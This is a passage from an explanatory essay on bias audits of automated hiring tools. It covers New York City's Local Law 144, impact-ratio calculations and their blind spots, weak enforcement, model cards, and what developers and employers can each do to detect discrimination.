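If reviewers cannot see a pattern, an audit might. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, tells employers not to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They also have to publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates

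impact ratio = share of the group scoring above the median / the highest such share in any group

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Audits under this law don't cover age or disability, so one would have provided no evidence about the claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined.

The median is also an odd place to measure, because it can miss a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above it, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0, but 14% of the men and 6% of the women reach the top tenth. An employer that interviews only the top tenth would select women at 43% of the men's rate. The law also allows audits to pool data from several employers, so the average can hide a bad result at one of them.

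Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. These counts are hard to interpret because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a person's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. An employer that says its recruiters only consult the score needs no audit, although the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study also only consulted theirs. An employer with a poor ratio has a further reason to decide that its tool is exempt, because a rejected applicant could use the published figure in court.

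The New York State Comptroller also criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place. Penalties of up to $1,500 per violation deter little if nobody detects the violations, and complaints are unlikely to reveal them when applicants seldom know that a tool was used to assess them.

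### What each party can do after release

A developer can give its customers much of the information about a model that they cannot see for themselves. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a short document with each model that states its intended uses, the data behind it and its performance for different groups, including combinations such as older women. For a hiring tool, the document should also state which label the model was trained to predict and why the developer chose it, which groups the developer did not test, and what the developer found when it looked for less discriminatory versions. The EU's AI Act will require some of this documentation for high-risk systems. A developer should also keep every released version so that an investigator can rerun an old decision, and should repeat the same paired tests on each new version before customers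 receive it.

Scale makes a developer's mistakes more damaging, but it also makes them easier to find. Suppose that a tool selects 20% of men and 16% of women, so the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. A tester needs about 1,450 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of significance. An employer with 100 of each a year would wait more than 14 years. A developer that combined the figures of 50 such employers would have enough in about four months, and could correct the tool for all of them at once. It would still have to examine its larger customers separately, because one employer's job descriptions can bring out a bias that the average hides.

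Contracts often prevent a developer from seeing how its product treats applicants. According to Lin's 2025 order, Workday's customers own their applicants' personal data, and their contracts bar Workday from looking at it except in cases such as a court order. This protects applicants' privacy, but customers could instead send the developer totals by group, without names. The law firm Duane Morris advises employers to review their rights to audit a supplier's tool, and a developer could likewise ask for the right to see its customers' results.

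Other duties belong to the deployer alone, in this case the employer. Only the employer knows who got interviews and jobs, how recruiters used the scores, and whether the people it hired did well. It decides whether the scores only set the order in which applications are read or also exclude some from being read at all. It has to tell applicants about the tool, offer disabled applicants an alternative to a personality test that would disadvantage them, and give somebody the authority to reverse a rejection or switch the tool off.

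An employer can also check the applications that its software rates poorly. If it rates 400 applicants "low", a recruiter could read 50 of their applications at random without seeing the rating. If five deserve an interview, the software has probably missed about 40 good applicants, and the employer can start looking at who they are.
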